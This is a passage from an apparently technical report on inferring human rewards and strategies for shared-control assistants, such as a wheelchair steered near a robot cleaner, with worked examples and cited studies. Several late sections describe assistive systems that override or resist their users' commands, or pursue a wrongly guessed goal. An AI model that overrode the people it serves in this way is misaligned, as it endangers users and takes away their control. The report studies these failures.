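- The user wants nothing at all, and takes the shortcut seven times in ten out of habit.

The second explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner in the first, so it is hardly more complicated. The third is simpler than either. All three predict the same commands but require completely different assistants. Recordings from more rooms wouldn't separate the first two, because the reversed user would give the same commands as the ordinary one in every room.

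Nobody would believe the second explanation, which is reason enough to reject it for a wheelchair user. A milder version of the problem is harder to dismiss, because a user who often steers close to the cleaner may be bold or may underestimate the risk of a crash. An assistant should respect the choice if the user is bold, but correct it if the user has misjudged the risk. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add assumptions about what people want that can't be derived from behaviour. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that this approach met significant practical difficulties.

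### What narrows the possibilities

Designers who assume a behavioural model can reduce the remaining ambiguity in several ways. The most direct is to record the same person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can determine a reward that depends on the state and action. In the shortcut example, suppose the user takes the shortcut on 46% of trips in the new room. Then 2c − p = −0.153. Subtracting this from 4c − p = 0.847 gives 2c = 1, so c is 0.5 and p is 1.153.

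The second room helps only if it changes the difference between the two routes. If both routes become two steps longer, that difference is still 4c − p, and the designers learn nothing new. Sampling error also limits how precisely they can estimate c. With 265 trips in the new room, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 56%, so c could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.71, even if the designers know the share in the old room exactly.

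Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning program choose the environments in which the person gives demonstrations. The program first records the person in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where the next demonstrations should add the most information about the reward. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

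The shortcut example shows why the choice matters. The last column gives the information, in the standard statistical sense, that one trip adds about c for each detour length. These values apply if the true c is 0.5 and the designers already know the old room's 70% exactly.

| Steps in the detour | Shortcuts if c = 0.5 | Shortcuts if c = 1 | Information per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (old room) | 70% | 70% | 0 |
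| 20 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 46% | 24% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 24% | 4% | 2.9 |

If the detour is very long, almost everyone will take the shortcut whatever their penalties, so their choices reveal little about those penalties. When both routes take 4 steps, they differ only in whether they pass the cleaner, so the log-odds of taking the route past the cleaner are −p.

Villin and colleagues have in mind settings where the environment is easy to change but a person's time is scarce. A simulated room fits that description. Their guarantees assume that the designers know the right features and how randomly the person chooses, but a wrong value for the randomness adds only a limited error.

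Designers can also fix part of the reward in advance, as the method based on a classifier and a few regressions does. Kang traces this approach to a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, which uses an anchor action whose reward is known in every state. Call this action a₀. Under the Boltzmann model, ln σ(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) − V(s), and therefore

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s, a₀, s′) · V(s′) − ln σ(s, a₀)

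Only the V terms are unknown. With one such equation per state, the designers can solve for V and then work out the reward of every other action:

r(s, a) = V(s) + ln σ(s, a) − γ · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

An economist who studies purchases can reasonably set the value of buying nothing to zero. A wheelchair has no such obvious anchor, since even standing still is undesirable for someone who wants to leave. A wrong anchor also distorts the other estimates. In the shortcut example, designers who fix c at 1 when it is really 0.5 will estimate a passing penalty of 3.153 instead of 1.153.

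### Keeping a set of rewards

When no extra data are available, designers can keep the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set, and decide how to act on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary reward from the set. Others plan for the least favourable reward, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The third group minimises the average loss over the set. Lazzati and Metelli favour this third approach and show that it can be carried out by planning with the average reward of a suitably bounded part of the set.

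The choice of bound affects the answer. In the shortcut example, suppose neither penalty can be negative and c can be at most 1. The average c is then 0.61, and the user is predicted to take the shortcut on 41% of trips in the new room. If c can be as high as 2, the prediction drops to 20%. The result is still a guess, but Lazzati and Metelli make it more principled by trying to choose bounds that don't favour any strategy in advance. They show that the popular choice, a uniform spread of rewards between −1 and 1, does favour some strategies.

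Data from several people can shrink the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can only remove rewards from the set. It is sure to remove some if that person spends enough time on states and actions that nobody has tried before and their own limit is tight enough. However, the method requires knowing these limits and assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which may be true of volunteers given the same instructions but is less likely among people at home.

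### When the strategy is enough

For one fixed room, designers of shared control don't need the true reward, because the repair method uses only the human strategy. With unlimited data, they could estimate that strategy by counting how often the driver gives each command in each state the driver reaches.

With limited data, designers use the inferred reward to predict the person's commands in states the recording doesn't cover, so the ambiguity in the reward can matter even if the room doesn't change. Skalse and Abate's result for an unchanged environment assumes that the designers know the person's complete strategy, and a recording of 265 commands falls far short of that. More trips in the same room will reduce this problem, especially if some start in dangerous positions.

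Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest that later work could use transfer learning to avoid inferring the human strategy again for each new task. That would require a reward that remains valid in a new setting, such as another room, and more trips in the old room may do little to provide one. Designers who have recordings from only one layout would do better to move the furniture and record the driver again.

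## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the person is false?

The wheelchair assistant exists because its user can't predict what the robot vacuum cleaner will do. Yet maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the same user knows how likely each of the cleaner's moves is and chooses almost optimally. If the user has different probabilities in mind, the designers will infer the wrong reward from the user's commands, and recording more commands won't correct the error.

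### Ignorance that looks like indifference

Suppose each step costs a user 0.5 and a crash costs 10. The shortcut saves 4 steps and has a 0.4 chance of a crash, but the user believes the chance is only 0.05. For this user, the shortcut beats the detour by

4 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5

A Boltzmann-rational user with these values takes the shortcut on 82% of trips. If the same user knew the true chance, the difference would be 2 − 4 = −2, and they would take it on only 12%.

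The designers see the 82% and want to infer the crash cost, K. For simplicity, assume they already know the step cost. They use the true chance of a crash, so

4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × K = 1.5, which gives K = 1.25

The estimate is an eighth of the real cost because the user believes the chance of a crash is an eighth of the true chance. The designers conclude that the user knows the danger and hardly minds crashing. An assistant that planned with this estimate would always take the shortcut and crash on 40% of trips, compared with 33% for the uninformed user without the assistant.

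Jansen and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their assistant uses only the human strategy, not the reward behind it. The fitted strategy is right at this junction, where the user does take the shortcut 82% of the time. The error appears where the designers have no recordings. Suppose another passage also saves 4 steps but has a true crash chance of 0.8, which the user again believes to be 0.05. The user still takes that passage 82% of the time, but the fitted strategy predicts 73%.

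Recording the user in a second room may not expose the mistake. If the detour is shortened so that the shortcut saves only 2 steps, the user's difference in value falls to 0.5, and the designers get K = 1.25 again. They would learn more from a room with a different level of danger. If the true chance of a crash were 0.1 and the user still believed it was 0.05, they would estimate K = 5. The designers could tell from two such different crash costs for one person that some part of their model is wrong, but not which part.

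Over 100 trips, the user expects about 4 crashes and has 33, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could hold this belief for long. But the same arithmetic applies to rarer and worse accidents. With a crash cost of 100, a true chance of 0.04 and a believed chance of 0.005, the user still takes the shortcut 82% of the time and the designers still underestimate the cost by a factor of eight. This user crashes only about once every 30 trips, so a short simulator session could easily include no crash to reveal the mistake.

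### Other explanations for the same commands

A false belief is only one possible cause of the 82%. In every row of this table except the first, the user minds a crash eight times as much as the designers think.

| The user | Real crash cost | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk and doesn't much mind it | 1.25 | Nothing, since the user prefers the shortcut |
| Believes the risk is 0.05 | 10 | Learning the true risk |
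| Knows the risk, but thinks of the detour on only 21% of trips | 10 | A reminder that the detour exists |
| Knows the risk, but gives a crash an eighth of its weight because it lies further ahead than they plan | 10 | An earlier warning |

The third user has a smaller choice set than the designers assume. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

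Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from one choice set, but the robot inferred a reward as if they had picked it from another. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right set. The table gives results for three kinds of mistake, with 24 cases of each.

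| Mistake about the choice set | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain the best route, but each also has routes that the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| The robot's set has all the person's routes, plus a better one that the person didn't consider | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| The robot's set has a better route that the person didn't consider, but lacks some routes that they did | 2.059 | 24.73 |

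The median regret was 0 in every case, so most mistakes did no harm. The severe failures in the last row happen when the person's choice is the worst route in the robot's set. One simulated person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person had other alternatives, all of them shorter and with less lava, so it inferred that this person preferred longer routes with more lava.

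Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set as a precaution. IRL in the wheelchair room already does this, since it allows for every route through the grid. No user can have considered a route outside the grid, so this should rule out the last row but not the middle one. In their one realistic case, which belongs in the middle row, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. The regret was 0.666. They drew the other choice sets at random, but acknowledge that people's blind spots aren't random.

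The fourth user in the first table doesn't look far enough ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues built limited foresight into IRL by fitting several strategies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. They used 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for highway drivers. Another program estimates each strategy's weight from the current situation. On held-out traffic scenarios, the method correctly predicted 71.8% of drivers' actions, compared with 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. The gain for pedestrians was similar.

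The inferred reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, so in these tasks the false assumption of unlimited foresight seems to have harmed the predictions more than the reward. However, nobody knows what the participants wanted, so both rewards could be wrong in the same way. Better predictions are what matter to designers who need only a human strategy.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

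Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person may depart from an assumed behavioural model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all strategies in the same order as the true reward does.

By that standard, a model of perfect choice tolerates no error, and the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models each tolerate only a wrong noise level. If the designers assume that a user chooses twice as consistently as they really do, every inferred weight is half as large as it should be, but the ranking of strategies stays the same. The ranking is sure to stay the same only if the designers infer all the weights. The earlier user had a step penalty of 0.5 and a passing penalty of 1.15. If the designers fix the step penalty in advance and make the same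 mistake about consistency, they infer a passing penalty of 1.58.

Under a looser standard, the inferred reward only has to identify the best strategies correctly. The Boltzmann model is then adequate for anyone who, in every state, chooses the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. It still fails for the misinformed wheelchair user, who favours the worse route. The causal-entropy model's tolerance for false assumptions about the person is somewhere between that of the Boltzmann model and that of the model of perfect choice.

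None of the three models tolerates a wrong transition function or discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would do only limited damage, and left the question for later work. In 2024, they showed that however small the error is, the inferred reward can end up at least 0.5 from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

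Only an unusual person would produce that result. Suppose the wheelchair slips 30% of the time after the command "right", but the user believes it slips 31% of the time, and values a slip at 6,900 and a straight move at −3,100. The user therefore expects "right" to be worth 0.69 × (−3,100) + 0.31 × 6,900 = 0, and drives like anyone else. Its actual value to them is 0.7 × (−3,100) + 0.3 × 6,900 = −100. An assistant that has watched this normal driving will choose "right" freely, and leave the user 100 worse off each time.

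If the designers allow only a few sensible features, a small false belief does much less damage. In the shortcut example, a user who believes the chance of a crash is 0.38 instead of 0.4 leads the designers to infer a crash penalty of 9.5 instead of 10. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results may not hold for a restricted set of rewards. For example, if only a single transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which strategies are best.

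Skalse and Abate also prove in the 2024 paper that, for any behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with the reward, two almost identical strategies can come from completely different rewards. Their proof shows this only for rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. A user with such a reward barely prefers one route to the other. If they take the shortcut on 50.5% of trips, they slightly prefer it, and at 49.5% they slightly prefer the detour, so an error of one percentage point, whatever its cause, can reverse the designers' conclusion.

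The caveat is less reassuring for brain-computer interfaces. If the decoder often garbles a user's commands, the recordings will resemble those of someone with a reward near zero, even if the user cares a lot about avoiding crashes.

### How bad the errors are in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a worst case. When actions are continuous, they can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They do this by altering the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the designers happened to record. A real bias is unlikely to line up with the recorded actions in this way.

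They then prove a bound for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / κ) · D

Here D is the average divergence, over the states the person visits, between their real strategy and the one the model predicts for their true reward. κ measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this property fails, but they expect it to hold for many natural biases.

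In the shortcut example, D is 1.29 for the user who believes the chance of a crash is 0.05, and 0.002 for the one who believes it is 0.38. So the estimate improves gradually as the user's belief becomes more accurate. If both the step cost and the crash cost are unknown, this one choice can't determine them both, so κ is 0 and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify a single answer.

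For a person with false beliefs about transitions, they prove that D is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the real probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, this comes to 800 times Δ. That is far too loose for designers to use as an estimate, but it does mean that the damage shrinks to nothing as the beliefs approach the truth.

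Experiments agree with the theory. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. In every grid, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed strategies.

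Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a program to imitate pooled recordings of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team made the assumed model more like these players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but both tasks had only one unknown number to infer: the value of the goal in the grids and the position of the landing pad in the game. With several unknown weights, errors in any of them could mask an unmodelled bias.

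Larger departures from the model can be very damaging. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards on the usual assumption that they were Boltzmann-rational. The results were sometimes worse than the initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the two rewards were nearly equal, so the standard model gets their relative sizes wrong.

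These findings are compatible. The errors are usually small when the model is nearly right and the set of possible rewards is small. The model isn't nearly right for a wheelchair user who can't predict the cleaner, so the errors may be larger in that case.

### Building the bias into the model

The most direct response is to replace the false assumption with a better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who discount the future hyperbolically, a pattern found in many psychology experiments. Such a person divides a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures their impatience. With k = 1, a reward of 10 one step away is worth 5 to them and a reward of 15 three steps away is worth 3.75, so they take the smaller reward. Ten steps earlier, the two were worth 0.83 and 1.07, so they planned to take the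 larger one. Standard IRL uses a constant discount per step, which never produces this kind of reversal, so designers would have to treat it as noise.

To use this approach, designers need to know from some other source which bias a person has, though approximate knowledge may be enough. When Chan and colleagues modeled the right type of bias but with the wrong strength, their program often still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption. Even assuming one model of short-sightedness when another was correct worked better than ignoring short-sightedness.

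They also found that a bias can help, as long as the designers know about it. In a simulated merging task, a driver had one of four possible rewards. Guessing among four gives a log loss, a measure of how little probability is placed on the right answer, of ln 4 = 1.386. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the program had a log loss of 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing, because all four rewards led to the same sensible merge. For a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities down to two. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

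Chan and colleagues tested different types of bias on 20 small random problems. At some strength, every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses made a person's behavior more informative about their reward than perfect rationality did. But the comparison is with people who never make mistakes, whose behavior reveals little about their reward, and every person in the study was simulated.

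A bias can also make commands less informative, even when the designers know about it. If they know that the wheelchair user believes the chance of a crash is 0.05, they can use that number in their equation and recover the true crash cost of 10. But a user who thinks crashes are unlikely gives them little weight when choosing, so each trip gives about 1/45 as much information about the crash cost as a trip by a well-informed user. After 265 trips, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.2, compared with 0.5 for the well-informed user.

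### Learning the bias from data

Designers who don't know a person's bias could try to learn it from the recordings. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's planning without telling it which bias to look for. This sometimes gave a better reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain. The researchers recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

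Better networks might well remove that obstacle, but they still couldn't separate a person's wants from their errors using behaviour alone, a limit that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. They would need some information beyond the behaviour itself.

The same is true of beliefs. As Rawat and Rust describe the standard approach in economics and machine learning, people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. If designers don't know those beliefs, they can treat them as a second unknown and infer them together with the preferences. In the shortcut example, let q be the chance of a crash that the user believes in. The recordings then give

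2 − q · K = 1.5, so q · K = 0.5

A believed chance of 0.05 with a crash cost of 10 fits the person's commands, and so does a chance of 0.4 with a cost of 1.25, because the product is 0.5 in both cases. Even from unlimited trips past this cleaner, the designers could infer only that product, not the chance and the cost separately.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this problem by first recording the person on practice tasks with known rewards. Suppose the designers run a game in the simulator where the user loses 0.5 points for each step and 10 for a crash. If the user takes the shortcut 82% of the time, then 2 − 10q = 1.5, so the user believes the probability of a crash, q, is 0.05. The designers can then use this belief to infer the user's own crash cost from their ordinary driving. This assumes that the user cares about the points as instructed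 and holds the same belief in both settings.

A single practice task generally isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If every recording shows someone walking to the same door, one explanation is that they believe every action leads to that door. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and can also restrict the believed outcomes to ones that some action could really produce. Their method can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

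In a simulated grid, causal-entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of people with false beliefs when it used the real transition probabilities. It succeeded when it instead used the beliefs that another method had inferred. When 12 people played Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

Reddy and colleagues used these beliefs to assist the players directly. Their program works out where a player expects a command to take the spacecraft and issues the command that will actually take it there. It works without information about the player's final goal. A wheelchair user who underestimates how far the chair coasts could benefit in the same way. The method seems less suited to mistaken beliefs about the cleaner, because no command to the chair can make the cleaner move as the user expects.

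### A person who is still learning

All these methods treat the person's beliefs and biases as fixed, although someone who keeps hitting the cleaner will presumably become more careful. Suppose the user in the shortcut example makes 20 trips with the false belief and then learns the true chance, so their share of shortcuts drops from 82% to 12%. If the designers pool the first 40 trips, they should expect shortcuts on about 47% of them and infer a crash cost of 5.3. After 200 trips, the estimate should be about 8.6, because the first 20 trips are a smaller share of the data.

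In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what can be inferred from a person who is still learning. They first assume only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards that of the best possible behaviour. Designers can then find the best action in each state by assuming it is the one the learner took last. But designers can't reliably find out how much better that action is than the alternatives, because a learner may settle on the detour without ever showing whether they dislike crashes a little or a lot.

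If the learner instead keeps making Boltzmann-type errors while their estimates converge on the truth, the frequencies of their actions reveal the actions' values. The proof requires knowing the noise level and fixing one quantity to set the scale, such as the sum of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that designers can also predict the strategy that such a learner ends up with. Designers don't need outside recordings here, but they must be confident that the person's estimates are converging on the truth. A user who meets the rarer and more serious accident once in 30 trips may take a long time to converge.

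### Setting a limit on how wrong the person is

Designers can also skip the behavioural model and declare only how far a person's driving may fall short of the best possible, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues do. They argue that likelihood-based methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't good for them. They also construct data on which their own method's error can be made as small as desired, while a maximum-entropy method with noise levels set from the declared limits keeps a constant error.

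In the shortcut example, the misinformed user loses 2 on each trip by the shortcut, or an average of 1.64 over all trips. If the designers set the limit on average loss at 1.64, every crash cost from 0 to 10 remains possible, including the true one. If they assume the user drives better and set the limit at 0.1, only costs between 3.6 and 5.3 remain, which excludes the true cost. The recordings don't show which limit is right, so the designers would need a separate assessment of how well the user understands the room.

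## Does the safety guarantee hold if the person's strategy was misidentified?

The guarantee does not hold in general. Jansen and colleagues prove that the blend meets the specification for a user who follows the inferred strategy. A real user who drives differently may face more or less risk, and the five-state example is small enough to show the difference.

### The same assistant with a different user

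In the example, the designers infer that the user takes each risky action half the time. They build an assistant that lowers the chance of reaching the bad state s2 from 0.25 to the limit of 0.21. With a human weight of b = 0.5, this assistant takes each risky action with probability 0.083. Now suppose the inference was wrong, and the real user always takes the risky actions. The blend then takes them with probability

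0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.541

The designers expected a 0.291 chance of reaching s2, but the chance is now (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.541)² = 0.258, which breaks the limit. The table gives this chance for three users who all receive the assistant meant for the middle user.

| Human weight b | User never takes a risky action | User takes them half the time, as inferred | User always takes them |
|---|---|---|---|
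| 0.582 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.258 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The optimisation was correct but used the wrong input. The assistant still helps the bold user, who would reach s2 with probability 0.36 without it, but not enough to meet the specification.

Much smaller misreadings also break the limit, because the optimiser left no margin. At b = 0.5, a user who takes the risky actions 60% of the time instead of 50% reaches s2 with probability 0.219, the same as the user who always takes them at b = 0.1. The probabilities match because the blend shifts by the error in the human strategy multiplied by the human weight, which is 0.05 in both cases.

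### How far the success probability can move

The same reasoning gives a bound for any room, using the total variation distance between the true human strategy and the inferred one. In each state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two strategies' action probabilities. For example, a 70–30 split and a 60–40 split are 0.1 apart. Let e be the largest such distance in any state, b the largest human weight, and H the number of steps in a trip.

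1. The autonomy strategy is the same in both blends, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The blends therefore differ by at most b · e in any state.
2. Imagine two wheelchairs side by side, one with the true user and one with the inferred user, that share their random draws as far as possible. While they are in the same state, they make the same move with probability at least 1 − b · e.
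3. Over H steps, the chance that they ever part is at most 1 − (1 − b · e)ᴴ, which is never more than H · b · e.
4. If they never part, they both succeed or both fail.

The two success probabilities can therefore differ by at most

H · b · e

For a trip of 20 steps with b = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the success rate could drop by up to 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. An assistant with a guaranteed success rate of 0.7 for the inferred user might therefore have a rate of only 0.2 with the real one. The sharper expression in step 3 gives a maximum drop of 0.40, so the rate could still fall to 0.3.

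The chance of staying safe can be far lower than guaranteed if the designers misidentify the user's strategy. Suppose a wheelchair must cross a ledge 20 cells long, where carrying out any wrong command tips it over. The designers infer that the user never makes a mistake, but the user actually gives a wrong command 5% of the time. The assistant never errs, and the machine follows the user on half the steps and the assistant on the rest, so it carries out a wrong command on 2.5% of steps. The chance of crossing safely is then 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, whereas the designers calculated 100%.

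Most rooms are more forgiving, because a wrong turn usually costs a step or two and the chair recovers. The bound treats every wrong turn as fatal, which is why it is so loose. A finer version counts how much each state matters:

change in success probability ≤ Σ_s visits(s) · b(s) · e(s) · gap(s)

Here visits(s) is the average number of times per trip that the real user's chair is in state s. The gap is the difference in the chance of eventual success between the best and worst actions in that state. If the gap is 0.1 in every state, the 20-step trip allows a change of only 0.05. In the five-state example with b = 0.5, the simple bound allows the risk to rise by 0.5 for the user who always takes the risky actions. The finer bound gives 0.048, which equals the actual rise from 0.210 to 0.258.

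The finer version also shows which errors designers should worry about. Suppose the chair passes through one cell beside the cleaner on every trip, the gap there is 0.5, and the designers have misread the user by 0.6. With a human weight of b = 0.5, this one cell can change the success probability by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. That is three times the effect of an error of 0.05 in each of 20 ordinary cells. Cutting the human weight to 0.1 in that cell reduces the figure to 0.03.

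Both founding studies lower the human weight in states where a crash is likely, which limits the damage there. But e is probably largest in those states, because recordings cover them poorly.

Under the simple bound, a margin in the specification covers only a small error. For the driver that Jansen and colleagues describe in detail, the blend's success probability was 0.747, or 0.047 above the requirement. If every trip took 14 moves and b were 0.5 throughout, this margin would cover misreadings of up to 0.0067 per state, which is far too small for designers to detect from a few hundred commands. Designers who want a usable bound therefore have to calculate the gaps, which they can do from the same model of the room.

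### What the drone test measured

Cubuktepe and colleagues looked at what happens when the human strategy changes. They altered their drone operator's strategy by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 in the probability of any action, and recorded how much the computed protocol changed. They also recorded the largest difference between the altered strategy and its repaired version.

| Largest change to the human strategy | Protocol moved (required success 0.7) | Size of repair (0.7) | Protocol moved (required success 0.9) | Size of repair (0.9) |
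|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.032 | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.036 | 0.345 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.037 | 0.534 | 0.101 |

Cubuktepe and colleagues recomputed the protocol for each altered strategy, so every row pairs an operator with an assistant made for that operator. The test shows that the design is sensitive to the human strategy, but the small, steady repairs don't show that an assistant built for one person is safe for another.

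Errors in the inferred human strategy seem to carry over almost fully into the protocol. A method that keeps the machine close to the inferred strategy will do so even when the inference is wrong. For the original operator, the size of the repair was 0.038. If the figures compare repaired strategies, as the study's discussion suggests, the first figure can be at most 0.038 + 0.1 + 0.032 = 0.170, which is exactly the value Cubuktepe and colleagues report.

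To test the effect of misidentification, they would have had to keep the original protocol, blend it with each altered strategy and recalculate the chance of success. They report no such calculation, but it is easy to do for the five-state example. The results in the table use the assistant designed for the coin-flipping user at b = 0.5, without changing it for the other users. The last column gives the highest human weight at which a new assistant, designed for each user, could keep that user's risk to 0.21.

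| User's probability of each risky action | Risk with the old assistant | Highest human weight with a new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.219 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.229 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.29 |

A new assistant meets the limit for all of these users if it takes more control from the bolder ones, while the old assistant meets it only for the first user.

Jansen and colleagues came closest to the missing test in a trial where one driver made intentionally bad choices and the assistant mostly corrected them. The result is mildly encouraging because a driver who steers badly on purpose has stopped following the inferred strategy, but Jansen and colleagues give no success rate for those choices.

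### Harms that leave the specification intact

The formal method can express only one kind of harm, a violated specification. Misidentifying the user's strategy can also hurt the user in ways that no check of the specification would reveal.

| Harm | Example in the wheelchair room | Does the specification hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk exceeds the limit | The user is bolder than the recordings suggested | No |
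| The machine pursues the wrong goal | The chair rolls through the doorway, but the user wanted the light switch | Yes |
| The machine overrides good commands | A careful user steers clear of the cleaner, and the chair goes close to it anyway | It can |
| The machine preserves mistakes | The user underestimates the cleaner, and the assistant treats the risky route as a preference | It can |

The careful user in the five-state example suffers the third of these harms. This user never chooses a risky action and, without the assistant, reaches s2 with probability 0.16. The assistant designed for the coin-flipping user, with b = 0.1, changes 24% of the careful user's safe commands into risky ones, which raises the probability to 0.201. The user is now less safe, but the specification still holds because 0.201 is below 0.21.

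### When the robot is wrong about the goal

Experiments with people show that a wrong goal mostly adds time and effort. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students control a robot arm with their own body movements and grasp the farther of two objects. In half the trials, the robot predicted the correct goal. In the other half, it wrongly predicted the nearer object until the user had clearly steered away. Trials averaged about 28 seconds, and those with the wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with the right one.

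The damage depended on how readily the robot took over. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid version, which never took full control, with an aggressive one, which took full control once its confidence passed a threshold. They estimate that the aggressive version saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases, a demanding standard when it has to guess what someone wants from a few noisy movements.

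A wrong guess can also stop the machine. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user who wants to open a drawer with a robot whose model includes only a notepad and a roll of tape. Both the drawer and the notepad are in front of the robot, so it interprets the user's first movements as reaching for the notepad. When the user turns towards the drawer, the robot keeps pulling towards the notepad, and the arm gets stuck between the two commands. This would not violate a specification that only forbids collisions.

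Dragan and Srinivasa prove that users can escape such a stalemate except in contrived cases, such as when the robot always cancels the user's command exactly. But the proof shows only that some command will move the arm, and the user still has to find it. The proof also assumes that the user can command any movement. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), a learned program translated simulated users' inputs into arm movements. Once a user's inputs had made the robot confident that the goal was the wrong coffee cup, no input moved the arm towards the right one. Changing the program's training restored the missing movements.

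Newer systems that use large AI models to guess the goal still have this problem. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people did tabletop tasks with a joystick and a robot arm. One existing system they tried, CASPER, guesses the task and then carries it out by itself. It often guessed wrong, and tasks took longer because users had to override it until it guessed right. Participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

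Even a correct goal isn't always enough. In the same study, users told *SAPS* aloud what they wanted, so it didn't have to infer their goal, but they still found that it "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last. It succeeded about 67% of the time on tasks for which it had no specific training. Eleven participants preferred Fu and colleagues' system, which gives the robot only a tenth of the weight, and only once its confidence in the goal exceeds 80%. That system's success rates and completion times were similar to those of unassisted control, but users spent less time working the joystick.

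People can also succeed in spite of a wrong inference. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), members of the public used a robot to pick up a cup while its assistance pushed it towards the wrong goals. They corrected for the push and still picked up the cup. That task allows time for corrections, but someone steering a wheelchair next to a moving obstacle may not have enough time to make them.

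### Good commands lost and mistakes kept

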